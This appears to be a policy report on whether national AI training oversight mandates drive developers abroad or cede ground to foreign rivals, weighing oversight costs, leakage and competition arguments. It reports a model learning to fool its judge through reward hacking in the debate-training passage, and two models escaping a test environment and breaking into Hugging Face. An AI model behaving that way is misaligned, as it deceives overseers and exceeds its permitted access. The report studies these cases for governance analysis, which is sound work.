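# Regulatory arbitrage and foreign competition as limits on national AI oversight mandates

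## What training oversight mandates require and how rivals could gain from them

A training oversight mandate is a legal duty to supervise, test or align an AI model in specified ways while its developer is training it. The duty would fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Oversight takes money and time, and a national law binds only developers within that country's jurisdiction. If one country makes its frontier developers pay for oversight during training, they might move training abroad, or stay and lose ground to foreign rivals that do not pay for it. Either way, the country would lose business and get less safety than it hoped for. How much less depends on how much money and time oversight takes and on how developers and their rivals respond.

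### How developers train and oversee frontier models

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a developer runs a huge amount of text through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. In post-training, the developer changes how the model behaves, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that five to ten American firms build them. Pretraining once took about 99 per cent of training compute, the computing power used to make a model. By mid-2025, according to the paper, industry observers put post-training's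 share at 10 to 20 per cent, and many expected it to grow.

Much of the supervision happens in post-training, because that is when the model's outputs are scored. A program can score answers to a maths problem with a known solution, but a research plan has no answer key, so developers rely on human experts or other AI models to score it. Expert labels are expensive, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Developers usually collect these labels separately from the training run, which delays training and leaves the labels out of date as the model changes. Supervision is harder still when a model does work that people cannot easily check. Methods for supervising such work, often with help from other AI systems, are called scalable oversight.

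One such method is debate, in which a model proposes a solution, a critic attacks it, and a weaker judge decides whether it is right. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind in actual reinforcement learning. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on maths problems, with a smaller, fixed model as judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to fool it, and scores kept rising while accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of the solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or the critic. When the researchers trained a critic alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher.

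The improvement required extra resources. To keep the two-player training stable, the team cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) by three-quarters. Only about half of each batch of training data taught the solver to solve problems, so the model needed more steps to reach its peak. Giving the critic separate parameters would have doubled the memory needed. The team also had to cap the length of the critiques, because an uncapped critic won by being verbose, and finding such fixes takes skilled staff. Kenton and colleagues give no single figure for the total extra resources. A version that needs fewer resources may be possible, since Elasky and colleagues found that one critique, without rebuttals, captured nearly all the benefit of a full debate. But debate helped in only three of their five pairings of models, and they measured how well judges labelled answers,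 not what happens when a developer trains on the labels.

Both experiments used tasks with checkable answers, which need scalable oversight least. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier developer using scalable oversight protocols in production. A government that required these protocols today would be doing so before anyone had published the full burden of using them.

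### What oversight costs

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike divides the cost of oversight, also called the alignment tax, into development costs (staff, compute, payments for human feedback), delay before release and lost performance. He proposes measuring lost performance by the extra compute an aligned model needs to match its unaligned counterpart. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. His rough guess was that aligning InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, took 5 to 20 per cent of the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. The work took about nine months the first time and about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Those figures describe models several generations old, and Leike warned that more capable models would at some point need different techniques.

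More recent papers measure individual methods. These are training costs:

- Screening pretraining data added less than 1 per cent to total training compute in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and 0.61 per cent in a lighter version.
- A way of choosing safer examples for fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) added 51 per cent to the compute of that stage in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), on a small model with seven billion parameters.
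- A defence against later tampering, in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026), made each step of safety training about four times as expensive.

None of the three affects the cost of running the model afterwards. Other safety measures add a cost every time someone uses the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes filters that screen conversations for dangerous content. The first version raised compute costs by 23.7 per cent, and its successor, about a year later, raised them by roughly 1 per cent. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one and is easier to monitor, but uses more compute per answer.

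These percentages have different bases. The 51 per cent and the fourfold increase are relative to a safety stage, not a whole training run. If that stage took 2 per cent of a developer's training compute, the first method would add about 1 per cent to the total and the second about 6. The distinction between training and running costs also matters for competition, because a developer pays a training cost once and can spread it over every later customer, whereas a running cost raises the price of each answer for as long as the product is on sale. Leike thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market because customers can switch models easily.

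Lost capability is the least settled item, but it doesn't look inevitable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) treats some loss of general ability as unavoidable when developers fine-tune for safety, and cites an experiment in which the safer versions of a reasoning model lost more. However, the synthetic training data in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) had only a marginal effect on general capabilities, and debate training made the DeepMind model better at maths. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, so alignment improved the product in that case.

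### A hypothetical mandate

Suppose a national oversight mandate requires every frontier developer in the country to use 30 per cent more training compute than it otherwise would, with all the extra going to oversight, and then to wait one month for a review before releasing the model. A developer that would have used 100 units of compute now needs 130. If it can get only 100, it has about 77 left for everything else.

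This is a heavy requirement compared with the methods that have been measured. Suppose post-training takes 20 of the original 100 units and all the new oversight happens there. The developer would then use 50 units for post-training, two and a half times the original 20. Large-scale debate training might use that much, though nobody has shown that it would. The number of months of lead a developer would lose under the mandate depends on how quickly it can add compute.

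The rule would also be hard to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several things that "training compute" might or might not include: computing used to generate artificial training data, failed runs that restart from an earlier point, and learning that continues after release. Under a percentage rule, a developer would have reason to count as little training compute as possible and to label ordinary work as oversight. The two kinds of work are hard to separate, since debate training improves both supervision and maths scores. Generous labelling would make the mandate cheaper to meet but would improve safety less.

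Most duties now in force for frontier developers concern disclosure, written safety frameworks, incident reports and audits. These take staff time and perhaps cause some delay, but they use very little compute. A developer that stays in a country under a reporting duty might still leave if a mandate raised its training costs by 30 per cent. Evidence on the effects of a costly training mandate is therefore largely indirect. It comes from other regulated industries, from products that companies have held back from strict markets, and from measurements of how far foreign models trail American ones.

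### Relocation, displacement and withdrawal

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where or how to work so that a stricter rule does not apply. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, published by United Nations University in March 2026, describes the usual worry that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move their work to places with fewer restrictions, but it gives no example of a developer that has done so. Governments can reduce the temptation by aligning their rules, but Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that rivalry between governments works against alignment, leaving both governments and companies to trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmented rules.

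The worry runs together three responses that call for different evidence.

*Relocation* happens when a company moves its headquarters, staff or training runs out of the regulating country. The evidence would be records of where each of these was before and after a rule took effect. Headquarters records alone would miss companies that move only their training runs.

*Displacement* occurs when developers stay where they are but lose ground to foreign rivals who do not bear the oversight cost. The evidence would be changes in relative capability and market share, along with an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. That estimate is the difficult part, because a rival can also catch up through its own research, better chips or copying.

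*Withdrawal* means declining to offer a product in a market to avoid that market's rules. Release dates and lists of countries where the product is available show it fairly directly. But withdrawal is poor evidence of relocation, since a company can withhold a product from a country without moving any researchers.

If the legislature applies the duty to training inside the country, a developer can escape it by moving its laboratory abroad, but not by withdrawing its product. If the duty applies to sales there, the developer would have to withdraw the product instead.

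### The leakage rate

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one country limits carbon emissions, some of the emissions may reappear elsewhere. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations panel on climate science, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them:

leakage rate = increase abroad ÷ reduction at home

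A leakage rate of zero means that none of the emissions a country cuts reappear abroad. A rate above 100 per cent means that the policy raises the world total. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* gives examples between the two. If a country cuts 100 tons and 95 reappear abroad, the policy still does some good, but few politicians would defend it. If 20 or 30 reappear, the policy is less efficient, but most of the benefit remains.

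The same calculation works for frontier training without the required oversight. Suppose developers in the regulating country would have done 100 units of it in a year. Under the mandate, they do 85 units at home with oversight and move the other 15 abroad. Foreign rivals respond by training 10 units more than they would have done. Training without the required oversight therefore falls by 100 units at home and rises by 25 abroad, a net reduction of 75. The leakage rate is 25 per cent, of which 15 points are relocation and 10 are displacement. If foreign training grew by another 60 units that year for unrelated reasons, that growth would not count as leakage, although critics might well blame the mandate for it.

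Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, reviewed studies of schemes that make firms hold permits for their emissions. Across 25 modelling studies, the average predicted leakage rate was 27 per cent, with a range from −8 to 90. Studies of what firms actually did found no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods, but they did find a significant shift of investment towards places outside the schemes, which a regulator looking only at trade would have missed. The investment shift also appeared in China's pilot schemes, where the average price was only about $5 a ton, so firms may move investment even when the cost is low.

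The reassuring half of that result applies poorly to AI. Most of the trade studies cover years in which the European Union gave vulnerable industries generous free permits, so many firms never faced the full cost. The IPCC also cites transport costs and product variety as reasons production tends to stay local, but sending a model's answers across a border costs almost nothing. One economic model in its review predicted leakage of up to 130 per cent under assumptions that fit frontier AI better than cement: economies of scale, strategic behaviour by firms and interchangeable products.

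However, leakage can be negative when cleaner methods spread. For example, firms under the Tokyo and Saitama schemes in Japan cut emissions at plants that the rules did not cover. Cheaper oversight methods could spread between AI developers in the same way. Wider coverage also reduces leakage. In a model by Paroussos and colleagues (2015), cited by Chen and colleagues, leakage through lost competitiveness falls from 28 per cent to 3 per cent if China joins the European Union's effort.

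The analogy with carbon leakage is weakest on displacement. Tons of carbon dioxide can be added up because each does the same harm whoever emits it, but one foreign model that overtakes the frontier could matter more than a hundred that trail it. A country whose mandate had a leakage rate of only 5 per cent could still lose its lead if that 5 per cent went into training the world's most capable model.

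## The case against acting alone

If an oversight mandate costs a country its lead in AI, the country gives up an advantage without removing the danger, because its rivals can still build the same systems. Opponents of acting alone conclude that a costly national mandate would defeat itself. Their argument has five premises:

1. The country with the most capable AI gains a decisive economic or military advantage.
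2. The leading country's lead is short.
3. Oversight during training slows developers down.
4. Foreign rivals will not bear the same cost.
5. Those rivals would handle the technology less carefully.

Anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary needs only the first four premises, since a mandate that loses the lead would then bring no benefit to offset that loss. President Donald Trump has argued this way. On 14 September 2026, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). People who take the danger seriously also need the fifth premise, because without it a change of leader would not make the world less safe.

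### The premises in their holders' words

Trump put the first premise most bluntly when he was asked in Ireland in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would itself help with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's AI adviser, had said in a January 2025 interview, quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), that Americans should not accept a world in which China could outcompete them and "reap the economic and military benefits".

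Neither politician explained why a lead of a few months would be decisive. In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) reconstructs the reasoning under the name "Regulation Sacrifice": a state should reach frontier capabilities first and lock in its lead before norms or treaties can erode it, so the national security benefit of each month gained outweighs any risk that oversight could remove. Abiri thinks this argument is wrong, but states it more explicitly than the politicians have.

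On the second premise, Sacks estimated in January 2025 that the United States was three to six months ahead of China, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. Two months later OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), told the White House science office that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Abiri draws the opposite lesson from similar evidence. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, and if advantages disappear that fast, giving up safety for speed gains very little. A supporter of the argument could answer that a leader renews a short lead with every new model and so can stay a few months ahead for years, but would then have to show that a few months matter a great deal.

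The best support for the third premise comes from a company that now wants more regulation. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of new models during training and testing, a month after two of its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company as saying that its stronger safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed "meaningful compute". OpenAI gave no figures. Abiri replies that well-designed rules often speed up innovation, citing companies that say good governance streamlines their work and carmakers that prospered under environmental standards. That may hold for clear rules on liability or disclosure, but it is much less plausible for a duty to use 30 per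 cent more training compute.

The fourth premise combines two claims. One is that Chinese companies will not obey American law. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, Lehane (2025) said Chinese companies were unlikely to abide by state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened American competitors with inconsistent standards. OpenAI called this benefit "regulatory arbitrage" in its submission to the White House, but the submission describes no company relocating, so its account fits what this report calls displacement.

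The other claim is that China will not impose similar restrictions on its own companies. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. Sacks responded by praising Trump's repeal of an executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in 2023. The order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", he wrote, adding "Obviously not", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Trump told CBS he didn't mind guardrails, but warned against rules that would put America in "a deep second position" and claimed that China doesn't restrict its own developers in a comparable way.

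Chinese AI developers are regulated too. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Chinese rules on what data developers may train on, what content a model may produce, and what registration and review a developer must complete before offering a service. The existence of these rules doesn't show that they cost developers as much as a training oversight mandate would.

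Wong and Fedasiuk also provide some support for the fifth premise when they write that Chinese authorities have so far treated model safety mainly as a matter of regime security. OpenAI's submission claimed that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain how to commit identity fraud and steal intellectual property. Neither point shows that a Chinese developer would be more likely to lose control of a very capable model, which is the risk that training oversight is mainly meant to reduce.

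### When a mandate would backfire

How strong the premises have to be is easier to see with numbers. Suppose that what matters is who first builds a model capable of causing a disaster. An American developer has a 4 per cent chance of causing one without the mandate and a 2 per cent chance with it. A less careful foreign rival has a 10 per cent chance. Without the mandate, the rival has a 10 per cent chance of getting there first, so the overall risk is:

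0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 10% = 4.6%

If the mandate slows American developers so much that the rival's chance of being first rises to 40 per cent, the risk goes up, although the American developer is now twice as safe:

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%

If the rival's chance rises only to 20 per cent, the risk falls to 3.6 per cent. The break-even point is 32.5 per cent.

These figures are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on the fifth premise. If the rival were exactly as careful as an unregulated American developer, with a 4 per cent chance of disaster, the mandate could not raise the overall risk however much ground American developers lost. The calculation also leaves out the first premise. Someone who fears Chinese military dominance as well as accidents would count any Chinese victory as an additional harm, so for that person the mandate would backfire even if American developers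 lost less ground.

### Any regulation, or only costly duties

Many versions of the argument cover far more than training oversight. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Vice President JD Vance had told a Paris summit in February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry", as The Hill's *Vance rips 'excessive' AI regulation at Paris summit* reports. The R Street Institute, a think tank, praised Vance in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* for rejecting precautionary regulation in favour of "permissionless innovation", the idea that developers should not need approval before they build and release something.

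Others object to particular kinds of rule. Sacks has complained about the number of state laws, saying that 1,200 of them could lose America the race, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he attacked a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, but accepted that government should address risks "in a targeted way". OpenAI's 2025 submissions were narrower still. In March it asked the federal government to shield companies from state rules on frontier model security, such as California's SB 1047, in return for voluntary cooperation. In August it suggested that California treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, so it apparently did not oppose all rules.

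The broad claim is hard to defend on the argument's own premises. Disclosure and reporting duties require so few resources that they could eliminate a country's lead only if that lead were almost nothing. The narrow claim, that a costly training duty would lose the lead, is much more plausible, because such a duty takes resources directly from the work that keeps a developer ahead. But the argument's best-known proponents were rarely responding to such a duty. They opposed reporting rules, state bills and approval before release, so their statements are weak evidence about what a training mandate would do.

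OpenAI has since moved away from its earlier position. In August 2026 it proposed a monitoring duty under state law, the kind of rule it had warned against in 2025. In September, according to ABC News, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". But he also asked for government help with international coordination, so he may still doubt that one country can do this alone.

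### Losing customers to cheaper models

The argument also has a commercial version, which doesn't depend on military advantage. Many of the best Chinese models are cheap and open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. If a mandate raises the price of American models or delays their release, customers will switch to Chinese ones, and American developers will have less money for the next model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding and cost roughly 40 per cent less, according to Axios. Sacks responded to the release with "This is how you lose the AI race", referring to American regulation.

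The most detailed public figures on switching come from OpenRouter, a platform that passes software developers' requests to many models. It counts usage in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*, reports that the platform handled 210 trillion tokens in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026. Six of the nine most-used models were Chinese and accounted for 111 trillion tokens, or 53 per cent of the total. The other three were American and accounted for 19 trillion, or 9 per cent. A year earlier, only one Chinese model had been in the top nine, and the platform's weekly traffic was about 7 trillion tokens.

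Spending on the platform is distributed quite differently from token use. The largest category of spending is writing code to implement a design. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 accounted for 22 per cent of that spending, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, for 10 per cent. DeepSeek's most popular model handled nearly a third of all tokens on the platform but accounted for only about 5 per cent of spending in this category. Roger Sheng, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, attributes the Chinese models' popularity to cost efficiency, according to Chen Qian's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026).

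OpenRouter's shares cover only part of the world market. As Liu notes, they leave out consumer apps, private installations, cloud platforms and everything that customers buy directly from a developer. The platform's users can change models easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than most customers. Its totals also swing from week to week. By early December, OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* showed DeepSeek's top model still in first place but down 28 per cent.

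The shift to Chinese models is still real, but it happened while American developers faced no costly training mandate, so oversight costs did not cause it. The figures do show that many customers will move to a Chinese model if it is cheap enough, so an American developer would struggle to pass a large new cost on to them. A training mandate might affect prices less than this suggests, since training is a one-off cost. A month's delay could hurt more, because customers who pay for the best model would have a reason to look elsewhere in the meantime.

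### Who gains from the argument

Each side accuses the other of self-interest. Abiri writes that the case for deregulation survives because technology companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read OpenAI's March 2025 submission as using American leadership as an excuse to request exemption from liability and from rules on frontier models. Chipmakers have a stake too. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, called the risks of AI overblown while share prices were slipping on the prospect of a slower build-out.

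The opposite charge is that leading laboratories want rules because rules hurt cheaper competitors. Sacks blames "companies seeking regulatory capture", and he and his podcast co-hosts linked the safety warnings of September 2026 to the growing threat from open-source AI (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also notes that the big American laboratories are issuing warnings while Chinese open-weight models take some of their business. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty could become a "moat" against smaller developers if it were extended to them. OpenAI likewise argued in 2025, when it was lobbying for lighter rules, that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young companies often cannot.

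The charge against the laboratories fits some rules better than others. A mandate that binds only American developers could protect OpenAI from an American start-up, but not from DeepSeek unless the law also restricted the use of Chinese models in the United States. Critics cannot argue both that a national mandate would hand the market to China and that the laboratories want the same mandate to keep China out. Trump's view of the laboratories' motives is also hard to reconcile with the charge, since he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them.

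These interests are a good reason to distrust cost estimates from anyone who would pay or profit, but they don't affect whether the premises are true.

### Which premises evidence can test

Evidence can test most of the argument:

- **The lead.** Comparisons of American and Chinese models over time can show how many months separate them, and how much of that gap comes from copying.
- **The delay.** Developers' records of compute, staff time and release dates can show how many months a given oversight duty takes.
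- **Rivals' costs.** Chinese law and the conduct of Chinese developers can show what oversight they already pay for and whether they would match more.
- **The response.** Company moves, product launches and sales after a rule takes effect can show whether developers leave and customers switch.
- **Rivals' care.** Safety tests of released models can show part of this, though not how a developer would behave with a more capable model than any it has now.

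The first premise is the hardest to check. No country has yet gained a decisive advantage from frontier AI, so nobody can measure how large a lead such an advantage would require.

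## The case for acting alone

A country can benefit from regulating AI alone if a rule prevents enough harm at home to justify its cost, whatever other countries do. On this view, a government can act without a decisive lead or an agreement with China. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who oversaw the review of federal regulations under Barack Obama, made this argument in September 2026, three days after Trump called the danger a hoax.

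### Harm at home

*AI Regulation and the China Question* (Sunstein, 2026) starts with laws that nobody would suspend just because China hadn't passed them. If smoke from a power plant damages a neighbour's property, the neighbour can sue for nuisance, and the Clean Air Act limits the same pollution. Both laws prevent damage inside the United States, so they are worth having whether or not China does the same.

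Climate change is a harder case because greenhouse gases do the same damage wherever they come from. Sunstein argues that a country still gains by cutting its emissions alone, because doing so also removes other pollutants that make people nearby ill and slightly reduces the damage warming will do at home. He also thinks acting first probably encourages other governments to follow, though he admits this claim needs more support than he gives it.

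AI companies are already liable for libel, trespass and fraud. Sunstein would add a commission that builds on such law, for example to protect cybersecurity. He says its rules must protect against serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation or endangering American interests. A rule against AI cyberattacks could fail these conditions if it also held back AI that defends against such attacks.

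A mandate to use 30 per cent more training compute would meet the first condition if the oversight worked, but its opponents dispute whether it would meet the other two. Sunstein therefore has a good answer to the claim that no country should regulate before China does, but not to the objection that this mandate costs too much.

His examples also differ from a training mandate in who they apply to. An American court can hold a company liable for fraud no matter which model it used, but a training mandate covers only models trained in the country. If American companies switched to Chinese models, the mandate would prevent less harm at home.

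In a comment on Sunstein's post, Matt Reardon accepted that some AI rules are worthwhile regardless of competition, but he thought the real dispute was about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against existential risk. Such rules restrict the same work that might win a winner-take-all contest, and nobody knows how likely victory or disaster is. Adding or removing a ton of pollution changes the damage only slightly, whereas a month's delay in AI might make no difference or might lose the whole contest. The pollution analogies are much weaker for these rules, and Sunstein's post has no separate argument for catastrophic risks.

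### When the leader is the first victim

One reply is that a catastrophe can also be domestic. If American AI throws America into chaos while China stays intact, America has still lost the contest. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* describes this as one of the more plausible ways to lose. The leading country usually runs the most capable systems first, in its own laboratories, banks and power grids. Hugging Face, which the escaped OpenAI models broke into, is based in the United States.

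The domestic-harm argument for a mandate still depends on how much a lead is worth. Suppose oversight cuts the chance of a domestic disaster from 4 to 2 per cent. If losing the lead would be as bad as the disaster, the mandate is worth having as long as it raises the chance of losing the lead by less than two percentage points. That limit rises to ten points if the disaster would be five times as bad as losing the lead, and falls to 0.4 points if losing the lead would be five times as bad as the disaster.

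The case for acting alone is strongest for accidents in systems that the leading country has installed itself. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic, which would cross borders, so a careless rival could harm Americans as badly as a careless American developer could.

A disaster could also reduce a country's lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicts that even a small AI disaster would cause a panic and lead the government to impose far stricter rules, as it did for aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If so, halving the chance of a near-term catastrophe would probably be worth 1 per cent of training costs. That seems reasonable given the low cost, but the essay doesn't estimate how much a panic would slow developers.

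### Whether deregulation buys security

Abiri argues more directly against deregulation, which he says makes sense only if three assumptions all hold: a short period of faster development produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than rushing with little oversight removes.

He answers the first by pointing out that American advantages in money and computing have not kept rivals far behind. In 2024 private investors put $109 billion into American AI and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Yet that year the gap between the two countries' best models fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. He attributes this to cheaper training, openly released models and researchers who change jobs. Scores bunch together when several models approach the maximum, so the tests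 may exaggerate how far China had caught up. But the gap narrowed without a costly American mandate, and Marcus likewise denies in *An open letter to David Sacks* that excessive regulation is why China is catching up.

Abiri's conclusion that such a short lead is worth little sacrifice is even stronger if slowing the leader also slows the followers who copy it. The conclusion fails if a short lead at the right moment can become permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised this possibility, since an AI system that improves itself could turn a small lead into a large one. Abiri replies that early rules on nuclear, chemical and biological technology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. His main example, the Chemical Weapons Convention, is a treaty, so it supports acting together better than acting alone.

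On the second assumption, Abiri's best evidence concerns delay. The American drug regulator's median review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. Clear procedures, fixed deadlines and enough staff can evidently make a review much faster. He also reports that China held back Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months for a security assessment. A one-month review looks bearable by comparison. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, add that more than 700 Chinese models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025, so review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry.

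Better administration cannot reduce the compute requirement, however. In the closest parallel, Abiri's example of carmakers, California's rule on zero-emission vehicles covered cars sold in the state, so foreign carmakers had to meet it too. Foreign AI developers would not have to meet a mandate on domestic training. Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites a banking law that raised the sector's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

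An Astral Codex Ten essay estimates that the testing required by the main American AI safety bills might cost $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion for a future training run. People at AI laboratories told its author that complexity, staffing and delay would raise the total to about 1 per cent of the cost of the run, and he allows another 1 per cent for the next round of rules. With that 2 per cent added, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large.

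Under the hypothetical mandate, the same calculation gives a 7.7-fold compute advantage. The essay treats a tenfold advantage as a lead of one to two years. If each equal multiplication of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the extra 30 per cent would shorten it by about 6 to 12 weeks, and the review would shorten it by another month. The United States would keep roughly four-fifths of its lead. If the lead is much shorter than a year, the review alone would use up a far larger share of it.

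Abiri tests the third assumption over three periods:

- **About a year:** Cheap AI helps foreign propagandists and hackers. The main remedies are labels that show where content came from, disclosure duties and legal liability, all of which need regulation.
- **One to three years:** AI could help many more people make biological weapons, and screening models before release requires rules that someone enforces.
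- **Beyond three years:** Developers may build systems that nobody can recall or correct after release, so control has to come earlier.

Only the later two periods give much support to a training mandate, because labels and platform rules can work without one. Abiri argues that democracies would not be guaranteed control of the most powerful systems by building them first, because others will steal, copy or modify them. That is a good reason to make developers protect their models, but it also means that others could remove the safeguards from an overseen model. Abiri concedes that one country's rules will probably be inadequate against risks that cross borders. His article makes a stronger case against removing safeguards than for an expensive mandate in one country.

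### When a binding rule helps the firms it covers

The case for acting alone would be stronger still if regulated firms gained from the rule. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show how this could happen. Their model has a regulator and two firms: a generalist, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use. They move in this order:

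1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for one or both firms.
2. The firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model to some level of safety.
4. The specialist raises the safety to its final level and sells the product.

Either firm can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest worked example, revenue equals the final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the firms share revenue equally, their profits are:

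generalist's profit = ½ × final safety − (generalist's contribution)²

specialist's profit = ½ × final safety − (specialist's contribution)²

These formulas give the following results under four possible rules:

| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
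| 0.5 for the generalist only | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the generalist, 1 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues first show that a weak rule can make a product less safe if it covers only the specialist. Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the generalist does, so the generalist finds it worthwhile to add 0.25 as well. With a minimum of 0.49, the specialist must reach that level to sell anything. The generalist can then contribute nothing, leaving the product's safety at 0.49 instead of 0.50. The paper proves that some weak rule has this effect whenever both firms receive part of the revenue.

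The second result is that suitable minimum safety levels for both firms can make both better off. Suppose the generalist builds to 0.5 because the specialist has promised to reach 1. The specialist earns 0.25 by keeping its promise, but 0.313 by stopping at 0.75. Stopping there would leave the generalist with 0.125, less than it earns with no deal, so the generalist won't invest the extra amount. A legal minimum makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues prove that a small enough increase in both firms' safety levels benefits both, again provided they share the revenue.

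The hypothetical mandate avoids the backfiring problem because it covers the frontier developer, which is the generalist in this model. But it doesn't cover specialists, so it resembles the third row of the table, where safety rises by half and the generalist loses a third of its profit. To get the result in the last row, the government would also have to regulate the companies that adapt frontier models.

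The model has no foreign rival outside the rule and no competing generalist at home, and customers pay more for a safer product. Higher safety costs therefore cannot drive customers to a cheaper, unregulated supplier, which is the main danger that opponents of a national mandate describe. In the last row, each firm earns 0.0625 more than it would without regulation, which is an eighth of its revenue. If the rule caused each firm to lose more than an eighth of that revenue to a foreign rival, both would be worse off. The results can help decide which firms a national rule should cover, but they cannot show that the rule would survive foreign competition.

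Abiri cites a different model, by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime (2024), that does include foreign competition. In that model, strict regulation becomes the best policy when foreign competition is strong. However, "best" here means best for consumer welfare, which could rise even while a country lost its technological lead.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that some companies may ask for regulation partly because they need to make credible promises. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" (Just Security, *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*) and said the government should be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Graylin and Rosenwasser call this a reversal, because leading American laboratories had long argued that they couldn't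 slow down while China would not. But Amodei would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips, which would hold back Chinese developers while American ones submit to testing.

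## The case for binding rivals at the same time

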